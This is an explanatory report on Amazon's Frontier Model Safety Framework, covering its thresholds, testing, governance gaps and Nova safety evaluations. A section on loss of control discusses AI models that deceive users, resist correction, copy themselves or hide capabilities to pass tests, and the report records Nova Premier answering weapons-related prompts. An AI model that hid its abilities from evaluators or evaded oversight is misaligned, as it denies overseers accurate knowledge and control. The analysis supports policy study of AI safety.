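# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and its stance on AI risk

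## What part does Amazon play in frontier AI?

Amazon is an American company best known for online retail and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). It develops its own advanced AI models, hosts other companies' models in its data centres and sells access to them, and invests in two of the leading AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2025 it published a Frontier Model Safety Framework, a policy on when it will hold back its own most capable models for safety reasons.

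A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model that counts as one this year may not next year. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Many developers keep the weights private and charge for access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, and the developer cannot undo the release. A safety framework is a document in which a developer names dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them.

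### Developer, host and investor

Amazon's cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts AI models on a platform called Bedrock, where customers can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself. Amazon earns money whichever model the customer picks, as Stan pointed out in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has long presented this choice as the strategy. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying, "There is never going to be one tool to rule the world." In December 2024, the same week that Amazon launched its own Nova models, he said many of its staff were building with Anthropic's Claude, and others with Meta's Llama or Mistral's models.

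Jassy repeated the argument on an earnings call in October 2026, when the business was far larger. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he told investors the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) passing through Bedrock had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year. He called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service AWS had ever had, and thought it could one day match EC2, the virtual computer rental service on which AWS built its business. He also predicted that within two or three years six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers have for them. If he is right, Amazon can do very well out of AI without ever owning the best model.

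AI laboratories compete for capacity in Amazon's data centres. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. In a podcast interview that the Chinese technology site Huxiu published as *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had sold all of its computing capacity for 2026 and nearly all of it for 2027, and that customers had already reserved much of 2028. He added that the laboratories would pay very high premiums for power and chips. Anthropic has worked with Amazon for years on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and OpenAI has agreed to buy several gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

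Amazon has invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic, its main investment in another company's models, and also has a stake in OpenAI. Anthropic supplies models to Bedrock and buys computing from AWS, but it also competes with Amazon's own model builders. Herrera (2026) judged in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* that, for most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value to the industry lay in hosting companies such as Anthropic, while it seemed stuck on the sidelines of model development.

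### The AGI organisation and the Nova models

In 2023, Amazon organized its effort to build large general models under a group it named Artificial General Intelligence, or AGI, after hypothetical AI that could learn and apply knowledge as broadly as a person. Its leader, Rohit Prasad, had joined Amazon in 2013 to work on the Alexa voice assistant, and the group was responsible for Alexa's AI as well as the new models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

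Amazon released its first Nova models on 3 December 2024. Micro, Lite and Pro were general models of increasing size and ability, while Canvas generated images and Reel generated video. Amazon sold all five through Bedrock and let customers adapt them with their own data, a feature that Fortune (2024) took to be aimed at businesses with specialised uses. The same month, Amazon opened a second, smaller research centre, the AGI SF Lab in San Francisco, headed by David Luan. He had co-founded and run Adept, a startup that built AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating web browsers and other software. Amazon had recently hired much of Adept's team and described the new lab as "seeded" by them. Luan announced the lab with Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher and Berkeley professor who had joined Amazon earlier in 2024, when it licensed the technology of his startup Covariant and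 hired its staff. The lab was meant to stay small, so that each researcher had a great deal of computing power, and to pursue risky research on agents. Its main product was Nova Act, a model and service for automating work in a web browser.

On 30 April 2025 Amazon released Nova Premier, then its most capable model. Premier could take in a million tokens at once, enough for a document of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video. Amazon also meant it to be a "teacher" whose output customers could use to train smaller Nova models that ran faster and cost less. Amazon tested Premier against the thresholds in its safety framework, which it had published that February.

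In December 2025, Amazon (2025) announced four second-generation models, called Nova 2, along with Nova Forge, a service that lets a company create its own variant of a Nova model by mixing in its own data at an early stage of training. In a memo of 17 December, which Amazon published, Jassy told employees that Prasad, whose organisation had built twelve foundation models, would leave at the end of the year. The news surprised people who had just seen Prasad present Nova 2 at AWS's annual conference, re:Invent. But according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025), two years of press coverage had described Amazon's work on Alexa and AGI as struggling.

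Jassy gave the work to Peter DeSantis, who had spent more than 27 years at Amazon, led EC2 at its launch in 2006 and later run the company's data centres. DeSantis's new organisation combined the AGI team with chip design and quantum computing, and he reported directly to Jassy. Jassy said he made the change because Amazon would gain from designing models, chips and cloud software together. DeSantis's background was in infrastructure, and Jassy gave the scientific lead to Abbeel, who took charge of the team that trains the base model, now called Frontier Model Research.

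Luan left in February 2026. In July, Amazon cut jobs across the AGI organisation, and Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, noted that the company would not disclose how many. Amazon then confirmed that it was closing the San Francisco site. The lab there had about 80 people at its peak, and more than a dozen of those hired from Adept had already left, according to GeekWire. Nova Act stayed on sale.

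On 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun to retire most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, and was moving resources to a single new frontier model under Abbeel. Amazon did not deny the report. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would keep supporting the Nova models that customers relied on and was "also investing in the next generation of frontier model research" (*Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, Asharq Al-Awsat). *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some employees called the retired models' status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on". Existing customers could still use these models, but nobody would be improving them. Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act remained current.

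Amazon's July cuts closed one lab, which worked on agents, but kept the group that trains base models. Some observers took the cuts as a surrender, and The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* went too far in concluding that Amazon had stopped trying to build the smartest model and would settle for selling AI. On 1 December 2026 the base-model group released its first flagship, an open-weight model named Ergo, which customers can use on Bedrock or download. DeSantis was still in charge. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) gave his title as senior vice president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing.

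### How far behind the leaders Amazon stands

In June 2026, Stan reported, DeSantis conceded to CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the biggest and hardest jobs. He hoped they would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". His wording is consistent with the claim that Nova was good enough for smaller jobs, where price and speed matter most, which is how Amazon had always marketed it.

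Amazon's own test results give a rough measure of how far it trailed the best AI systems in spring 2025. In its technical report on Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) compared the model with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, Premier solved 42.4%, Claude 62.3% and GPT-4.5 38.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Premier answered 57.1% correctly, Claude 68.0% and GPT-4.5 71.4%. Amazon made the comparison with Claude's extended reasoning mode switched off, so the gap was probably wider than these figures suggest.

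Nova 2 looked closer to the frontier. By Amazon's count, which DeepLearning.AI's newsletter relayed in *Amazon Steps Forward*, its flagship Nova 2 Pro equalled or beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Such counts are a weak measure because they give a narrow win the same weight as a heavy loss, and the developer chooses which benchmarks to include. DeSantis made his admission half a year after Amazon published these figures.

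The most recent evidence is from 1 December 2026, when Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores beside those of the leading closed models. Amazon built two of the tests below from tasks in its own businesses and kept those tasks out of the training data. "AI SWE" covers software engineering, and "Ultra Long Horizon" covers very long tasks. The other three tests are public. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

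| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 (previous generation) | Claude Opus 4.8 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

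These figures put Ergo ahead of the previous generation of closed models and well behind the current one. The gap depends on the kind of work. Ergo matches the leaders on DeepSWE, but GPT-5.5 nearly does too, which suggests that this test no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. The gap is larger on long tasks, where Fable 5.2 succeeded about three and a half times as often as Ergo. Amazon designed and ran the two internal tests itself, so any bias would more likely favor Ergo, and its deficit on them is probably real. Ergo compares much better with other open-weight models. It leads them on Amazon's internal tests, although the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

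None of these tests measures danger. Developers test for dangerous abilities separately, because a model can lag at software engineering and still have dangerous knowledge about pathogens. The general ranking still matters to Amazon's safety policy, because the framework covers the models that Amazon builds, and building models is the smallest of its three roles. If an AI model soon gives serious help to someone making a weapon or attacking computer networks, the first such model will more likely come from Anthropic or OpenAI than from Amazon. A company whose models trail the field also gives up little by promising to hold back a dangerous one. Amazon would give up more if Abbeel's group caught up, as DeSantis says he wants.

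Amazon has far more influence on frontier AI as a host and investor than as a developer. It sells access to models more capable than any of its own, and it supplies computing power that the leading laboratories need and cannot easily replace at short notice. Its decisions about which models to offer, and what conditions to attach to its investments and computing power, could therefore matter more to the safety of frontier AI than any decision it makes about Nova or Ergo.

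## What does the Frontier Model Safety Framework commit Amazon to?

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework is a five-page voluntary policy with a three-page appendix on computer security. In it, Amazon promises that if one of its own frontier models reaches a set level of dangerous ability, it will not release the model until it has added adequate safeguards. Amazon wrote the framework to keep a promise it made at an international summit, so the terms of that promise are a fair standard for judging the framework.

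### From Seoul to Paris

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework about severe risks before the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. Amazon published its framework the same month.

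The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits its signatories to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. It had to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the signatories would describe in advance what they would do if one had. "In the extreme", they would neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders played in assessing their models and frameworks.

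Amazon met the deadline, which several other companies missed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework by late 2025 and six that had promised one but not published it, including Mistral AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists a framework for each of its members, including Amazon.

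Amazon thanks METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models, for feedback during the framework's drafting. METR knew the subject well, having introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. But Amazon does not say what METR recommended or which suggestions it accepted, and the acknowledgement is not evidence that METR approved of the final text.

### The three thresholds

Companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains. Amazon calls its own Critical Capability Thresholds and sets one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations (attacks on computer systems), and automated AI research and development.

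| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model provides | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Expert-level, interactive instruction" that gives "material uplift" over other publicly available research or tools | The user can "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |
| Offensive cyber operations | "A moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work | "Material uplift" over other publicly available research or tools | The user can find "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and also automate their development and exploitation |
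| Automated AI research and development | Amazon specifies no user | A replacement for human researchers | The model can do all the work of researching, developing and deploying frontier models "that will pose severe risk" |

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available tools. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial, where one group attempts the task with the model and another without it. Amazon does not say how much uplift counts as "material". Suppose that 5% of novices complete a hard step in making a pathogen without the model, and 15% complete it with the model. The model has tripled their success rate, but 85% of them still fail, so two careful scientists could disagree about whether the uplift is material.

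The comparison with "publicly available" tools is also a problem, because Amazon gives internet search as its example but does not specify whether other companies' AI models count. If they do, a dangerous new Amazon model gives little uplift to a user who can already get the same help from a better model elsewhere. Each release by a competitor would then make Amazon's thresholds harder to cross. This matters a good deal for Amazon, because its models trail the field. Some competitors use a fixed baseline instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares extracts from twelve companies' policies, shows that OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures uplift in CBRN weapons against a baseline without generative AI.

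For CBRN weapons, the threshold requires that the user be able to "produce and deploy" them, which covers every step from raw materials to an attack. A model that guided a novice through the chemistry but not the delivery would not meet it. A model that helped a trained biologist design a new pathogen but was too technical for a beginner to follow probably wouldn't either. OpenAI had a separate level for help to experts with new threats, and Anthropic had one for help to state weapons programmes. Amazon does not explain its choice, although the Seoul text called for an explanation. It may have reasoned that helping novices adds the most risk because they far outnumber experts.

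A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break in. New ones are especially dangerous because defenders do not know about them and have no fix ready. Amazon does not define "high-value", but the phrase presumably refers to flaws in important or widely used software. The threshold assumes that the user is a "moderately skilled actor", someone with a student's knowledge, who needs much more help than a professional. A model that made professional hackers five times faster might therefore stay below the threshold. The model must also help with both discovery and automation. In the extracts that METR collected, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model that ran attacks from start to finish using known flaws could therefore reach OpenAI's level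 but not Amazon's.

The threshold for AI research is the highest of the three because it requires "fully automating" the research. A model that did nine-tenths of the work would not reach it, even though it could speed up the research enormously. Read literally, the definition also requires the resulting models to "pose severe risk". Anthropic and OpenAI each had a lower threshold as well as a high one. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and OpenAI's was a model as useful as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of its researchers. Amazon has only a high threshold, so it has no agreed point at which to start preparing.

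### How Amazon tests a model and decides on its release

Amazon tests in two stages. The maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If the model has crossed a threshold, Amazon adds protections and runs a safeguards evaluation to check whether they are adequate. Keeping the stages separate is sensible because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them, and a tester who saw only the refusals would underestimate what a determined user could get out of it.

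Amazon promises to test its models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could meaningfully increase a model's abilities. It accepts that one test will rarely be enough and lists several methods. Automated benchmarks, some public and some that Amazon built privately with experts, let it compare models easily. Red teamers, experts from inside and outside the company, try to get the model to produce harmful output. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not.

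Amazon's protections are of two kinds, safety and security. Safety measures stop users from reaching a model's dangerous abilities. Amazon's examples include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to behave as intended, and filtering both user prompts and model answers. Amazon also tries to make models resistant to harmful retraining by customers, and it has procedures for fixing reported faults. Security measures stop outsiders and rogue employees from stealing the model's weights or switching off its filters. Amazon encrypts model data, trains its models on isolated networks, and requires engineers to belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware token.

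Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks for the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gave Amazon 74% for its security measures, the highest mark of any company. The score reflects Amazon's long experience of guarding other people's data. The framework describes the measures in unusual technical detail, including the use of mathematical proofs to check some security software. However, Amazon already applies most of these measures to all its systems. It calls them a baseline and writes that it is designing more advanced protections for when models reach the thresholds, but it does not specify what those will be.

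If an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the testing team must report it to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then reviews the plan for reducing the risk and how the team will check that it works, and must approve the protections before deployment. The leaders also review the results of the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on release. When Amazon launches a frontier model, it publishes information about the evaluation in the model's documentation.

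Amazon names three recipients for the report but doesn't specify who makes the decision. "Senior leadership" could mean those three, the chief executive or a larger group. The senior vice president for model development, presumably Peter DeSantis under the present organisation, has an obvious interest in the outcome because his job is to help Amazon's models catch up. The Chief Security Officer and the lawyers have less to gain from a launch, but Amazon gives neither of them a veto.

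### A model that crosses the cyber threshold

Suppose, for example, that Amazon is training a new coding model, Model X, and halfway through training it solves far more hacking puzzles than its predecessor. The threshold depends on what a person can do with the model, so the testers cannot tell from the puzzles alone whether Model X has crossed it. They therefore hire professional hackers, who use Model X to find several unknown flaws in a popular web server. Then they run an uplift study, in which eighty graduates with some security training spend a week trying to find a new flaw in widely used software and build an automated attack on it. Two of the forty who have only the internet and the usual tools succeed, compared with seventeen of the forty who also have Model X.

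The testers conclude that the difference between two and seventeen is material, and they send their report to the three recipients. Amazon must now protect the weights against theft and may not deploy the model without appropriate safeguards. Amazon may keep training Model X and letting its own engineers use it.

The development team trains the model to refuse requests for working attacks, adds filters, and limits access to the weights. Senior leaders review the plan. In the safeguards evaluation, red teamers get a working exploit from the protected model in 30 of 100 attempts. The framework's example of adequate protection is "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors", and the leaders judge that 30% is too reliable, so they delay the release. After another month of work, the figure falls to 2 in 100, the leaders approve the launch, and Amazon publishes a summary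 of the tests.

Model X can still hack when it is released, but users will have more trouble getting it to do so. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one working exploit. Amazon's leaders could reasonably answer that its monitoring would catch a user who made fifty such requests, or they could decide that 2% was still too high. The framework allows either decision because it sets no figure for adequate protection.

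### How Amazon's framework compares with the others

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve policies as they stood in December 2025. It found eight of them in Amazon's.

| Element | Companies with it, out of 12 | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes |
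| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Testing for a model's full abilities | 7 | Yes |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Updating the policy | 12 | Yes |

METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a "yes" can cover anything from a sentence to a detailed procedure. METR could quote little from Amazon about testing for a model's full abilities beyond its aim of finding the model's "outer bounds". OpenAI and Anthropic described how they would run such tests, for instance by using versions of a model that rarely refuse and by giving the model good tools. METR had advised Amazon on its draft, which could have made it lenient, but its comparison consists mostly of quotations that anyone can check.

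Stelling and colleagues judged the strength of each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, the median. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. These standards are harsh for a young field, and a company that combined the best passage from every policy would still have reached only 54%. The researchers scored only what companies had written, not what they did. On this evidence, Amazon's framework is ordinary, with unusually good security provisions and few distinctive ideas about anything else.

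### No threshold for loss of control

Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it in time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades such events by severity. The mildest cause some harm or inconvenience, while more serious ones do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Amazon has no threshold for any of these events, and it lists no test of whether a model deceives its users, resists correction or copies itself to other computers.

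The omission was common. According to METR, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among their main dangers in December 2025. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, had a threshold for models that can replicate themselves, and Microsoft had one for advanced autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI listed the same three dangers as Amazon, though OpenAI worded them slightly differently. Unlike Amazon, OpenAI also kept a list of abilities that it thought needed more research, including undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly on tests.

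Amazon could reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of misalignment well, and that a threshold testers cannot apply may give false comfort. Google DeepMind called its levels for misalignment exploratory and illustrative. xAI did set a numerical threshold, but it was weak, because xAI would deploy a model that lied in less than half the cases on a test of honesty. Amazon could also argue that its threshold for automated research covers the most worrying case, since people would struggle to control a model that can run an entire AI laboratory.

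This argument only partly works. Amazon justifies the research threshold by the danger that automation would speed up the development of models that pose "enhanced CBRN, Offensive Cybersecurity, or other severe risks". "Other severe risks" could include loss of control, but the protections that follow are aimed mainly at malicious people. Filters and refusals keep users from misusing a model, but they do much less if the model itself is the problem, and least of all if it is working inside the company. A deceptive model could also defeat the first stage of testing by hiding what it can do, and Amazon describes no check for that. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, directs developers to reduce this danger in their tests and lists loss of control alongside CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Amazon's framework also leaves out manipulation.

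Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, submitted in October 2025, still named the same three areas. It also reported that Amazon gave £5 million to an international project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Research funding is useful, but it does not establish when Amazon should hold back a model. The framework gives two examples of investment in safety research, and Amazon closed one of them, the AGI SF Lab, in 2026.

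### Training and internal use

Amazon promises to hold back deployment but not to stop training. METR found conditions for halting development in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not in those of Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere.

On this point, Amazon endorsed a stricter commitment in Seoul than the one in its own framework. Signatories agreed to develop and deploy a model further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme not to "develop or deploy" it at all. Promising not to do one thing or another ordinarily means promising to do neither, so it would be a strained reading to say that a company could keep this commitment just by not deploying the model.

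For weapons and hacking, the gap may not matter much. The danger comes mainly from outsiders who want to misuse a model, and they cannot use one that Amazon keeps to itself. They could steal it, but Amazon promises to add security measures once it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, and the wording does not delay these measures until release. Halting training could also hinder work on making the model safer.

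Amazon's rule applies too late for automated research. A model that can replace human researchers is most useful inside an AI company, where it can build the next model. Amazon could use it this way for months without deploying it to the public. Since public deployment triggers the leaders' decision, that decision would come after much of the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

It is also unclear whether the commitment covers a release to a few chosen customers. Amazon writes in some places that it will not "publicly" deploy or release a dangerous model, and in others simply that it will not deploy it.

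Meta has since softened its language on this point. In the version of its policy that METR quoted, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. In a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta wrote that it would "deploy or develop" a dangerous model once it had defined, put in place and validated the safeguards. Development still depends on safeguards, but that sentence no longer includes an explicit promise to stop.

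### High thresholds and no numbers

Most companies share Amazon's reluctance to commit to figures. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and none scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users may get past them. Some companies have set figures, however. Magic's threshold for hacking included a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research included a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

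Microsoft defended using words instead of numbers on the grounds that the science is young and companies need flexibility across different models. This argument has some merit because a precise number can still measure the wrong thing, as xAI's honesty test suggests, and developers may learn to train their models to pass such tests. Expert judgment based on several kinds of evidence may be more reliable than a formula.

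But Amazon could keep the flexibility and still give outsiders something to check by publishing, before each round of tests, the result that would count as crossing the threshold. If Amazon chooses the standard after seeing the results, outsiders can't tell whether a model is safely below the threshold or Amazon has given it the benefit of the doubt. The Seoul text also calls on signatories to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which is hard to do when the threshold isn't fixed.

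A high threshold is defensible if crossing it triggers an exceptional response, but Amazon's text is unclear about whether it does. The filters, refusals and data checks it gives as examples are measures Amazon already uses. Stelling and colleagues also criticized Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere for not specifying which safeguards apply at which level. A model that crosses Amazon's threshold gets a special review and a second test, but the framework does not guarantee it stronger protections than an ordinary Nova model gets. It requires only that Amazon's leaders find those protections appropriate.

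Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon did not reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic argued that their own model would then add little risk, but the clause weakens their commitments. Amazon's comparison with "publicly available" tools could have a similar effect, but only if Amazon chose to count other companies' models as tools.

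### Who can overrule Amazon

The framework does not require any outside body to approve a release. In the policies that METR compared, the final decision generally rests with a company's own executives or board, and none required approval from a government agency. A company can fairly argue that the people accountable for a product should decide whether to sell it.

Several competitors nevertheless accepted weaker checks that Amazon did not. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual external audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, though only of its procedures. OpenAI gave a board committee the power to examine safety decisions and the board the power to reverse them. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon and six other companies 0% for internal audit. They gave Amazon 10% for having a management committee on risk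 and 75% for its go/no-go procedure, which tied for the highest score. Amazon therefore has a reasonably clear procedure, but nobody independent is responsible for checking that its leaders follow it.

In its report on the Hiroshima process, Amazon named METR and a firm called Nemesys Insights as independent testers of Nova Premier. The framework describes working with outside specialists as a practice, but does not commit Amazon to involve them before releasing a model or to publish what they find. It also does not commit Amazon to tell anyone about a dangerous model that it decides not to launch, because the duty to publish begins with a launch.

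### Whose models the framework covers

The framework covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon", not the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral that customers use through Bedrock. There is a good case for leaving those models to their developers, who know them best and can test them during training, long before any cloud company sees them. The Seoul commitments also apply to each organisation's own models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have their own frameworks.

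The case is weaker for Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but, Stelling and colleagues found, had still not published a framework by late 2025. When a developer has no policy of its own, Amazon's framework still doesn't cover its models, even though Amazon sells access to them and could refuse to.

The framework applies less clearly to versions of Amazon's models that customers make with Nova Forge. Amazon promises to test again before a major update to a deployed model, but a customer-trained version may not count as an update or as a model that Amazon developed. The framework also promises in general terms to make models resistant to harmful retraining. Whether that resistance works when a customer adds data early in training, as Forge allows, is a technical question, and Amazon has written no rule for that case.

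Amazon never defines "frontier model", so it also decides which of its models the framework covers. The Seoul text reserves the term for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". By that definition, Amazon could have argued that Nova was too far behind to need testing. It took the more cautious view and applied the framework to Nova Premier. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues report the results for each of the three thresholds in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*.

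## How did Amazon test its Nova models, and what did it find?

Amazon has published full safety evaluations of two Nova models under the framework. Krishna and colleagues, a team at Amazon, reported on Nova Premier in July 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered Nova 2 Lite the following January. Both reports concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and safe for public release.

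By then, Premier had been on sale for nearly ten weeks and Lite for eight. The technical reports Amazon published at each launch gave its safety conclusions but not the scores behind them. Both models are now far behind the leading models, so the results matter mainly because they show what Amazon knew when it released them and how it judges whether a model is safe.

### The benchmark scores

Each evaluation combined automated benchmarks with tests involving people. Amazon compared its models only with earlier Nova models, so the scores don't show how Nova performed relative to competitors' models. "Nova Pro" below is the first-generation model from December 2024, and all figures are percentages of the maximum score.

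| Benchmark | What it measures | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge of biology (1,273 multiple-choice questions) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous knowledge of chemistry (408 multiple-choice questions) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the right fix for an error in a laboratory procedure (108 questions) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | Finding such errors without a list of answers to choose from (800 samples) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
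| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in complex virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cybench, unguided | Solving hacking puzzles alone (40 puzzles) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | Solving the same puzzles with step-by-step guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Premier and Lite both did better on the virology test than the average expert virologist, who scored 22.1% even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues mention the experts' score only to show how hard the test is. They first published Premier's result in the report on Lite, nine months after Premier went on sale. Answering written questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out, so the result does not mean that a novice with Premier could have made a virus. But Amazon's threshold for weapons begins with "expert-level, interactive instruction", and the scores were evidence that its models had some of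 the knowledge such instruction needs.

Lite barely improved on Premier in biology, although it was much better at reasoning. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 gives scores of 91.0% for Lite and 17.3% for Premier on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Amazon does not explain the small gain in biology. Lite is probably a smaller model that stores fewer facts, and Amazon may have removed more hazardous material from its training data. Lite may also have refused some of the biology questions, in which case its scores understate its knowledge.

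### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

For Premier, Amazon used Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that assesses weapons risks. Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts independently scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 prompts, including 44 that the experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate, which implies that the experts gave about 72 prompts that label.

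Premier's direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The experts rated the danger of these answers at 4.2 out of 10. Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely" displayed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

This is a poor result for Premier's refusals, and Krishna and colleagues do not describe any fix or retest. It also does not show whether Premier provides uplift, because nobody compared people with and without access to it. Amazon's launch model card mentions uplift studies with Nemesys, but the fuller report contains no such comparison. The card also describes other outside testing, in which the Gomes Group studied how alternative names for chemicals affected the model's safeguards, Deloitte tested knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and Nemesys explored threats to nuclear facilities. Amazon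 published no results from this work.

For Lite, Nemesys ran a far larger study with nearly 800 participants. It placed Lite below the "overall" CBRN threshold but found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of the topic. Krishna and colleagues cover this in one paragraph and do not say how large the uplift was.

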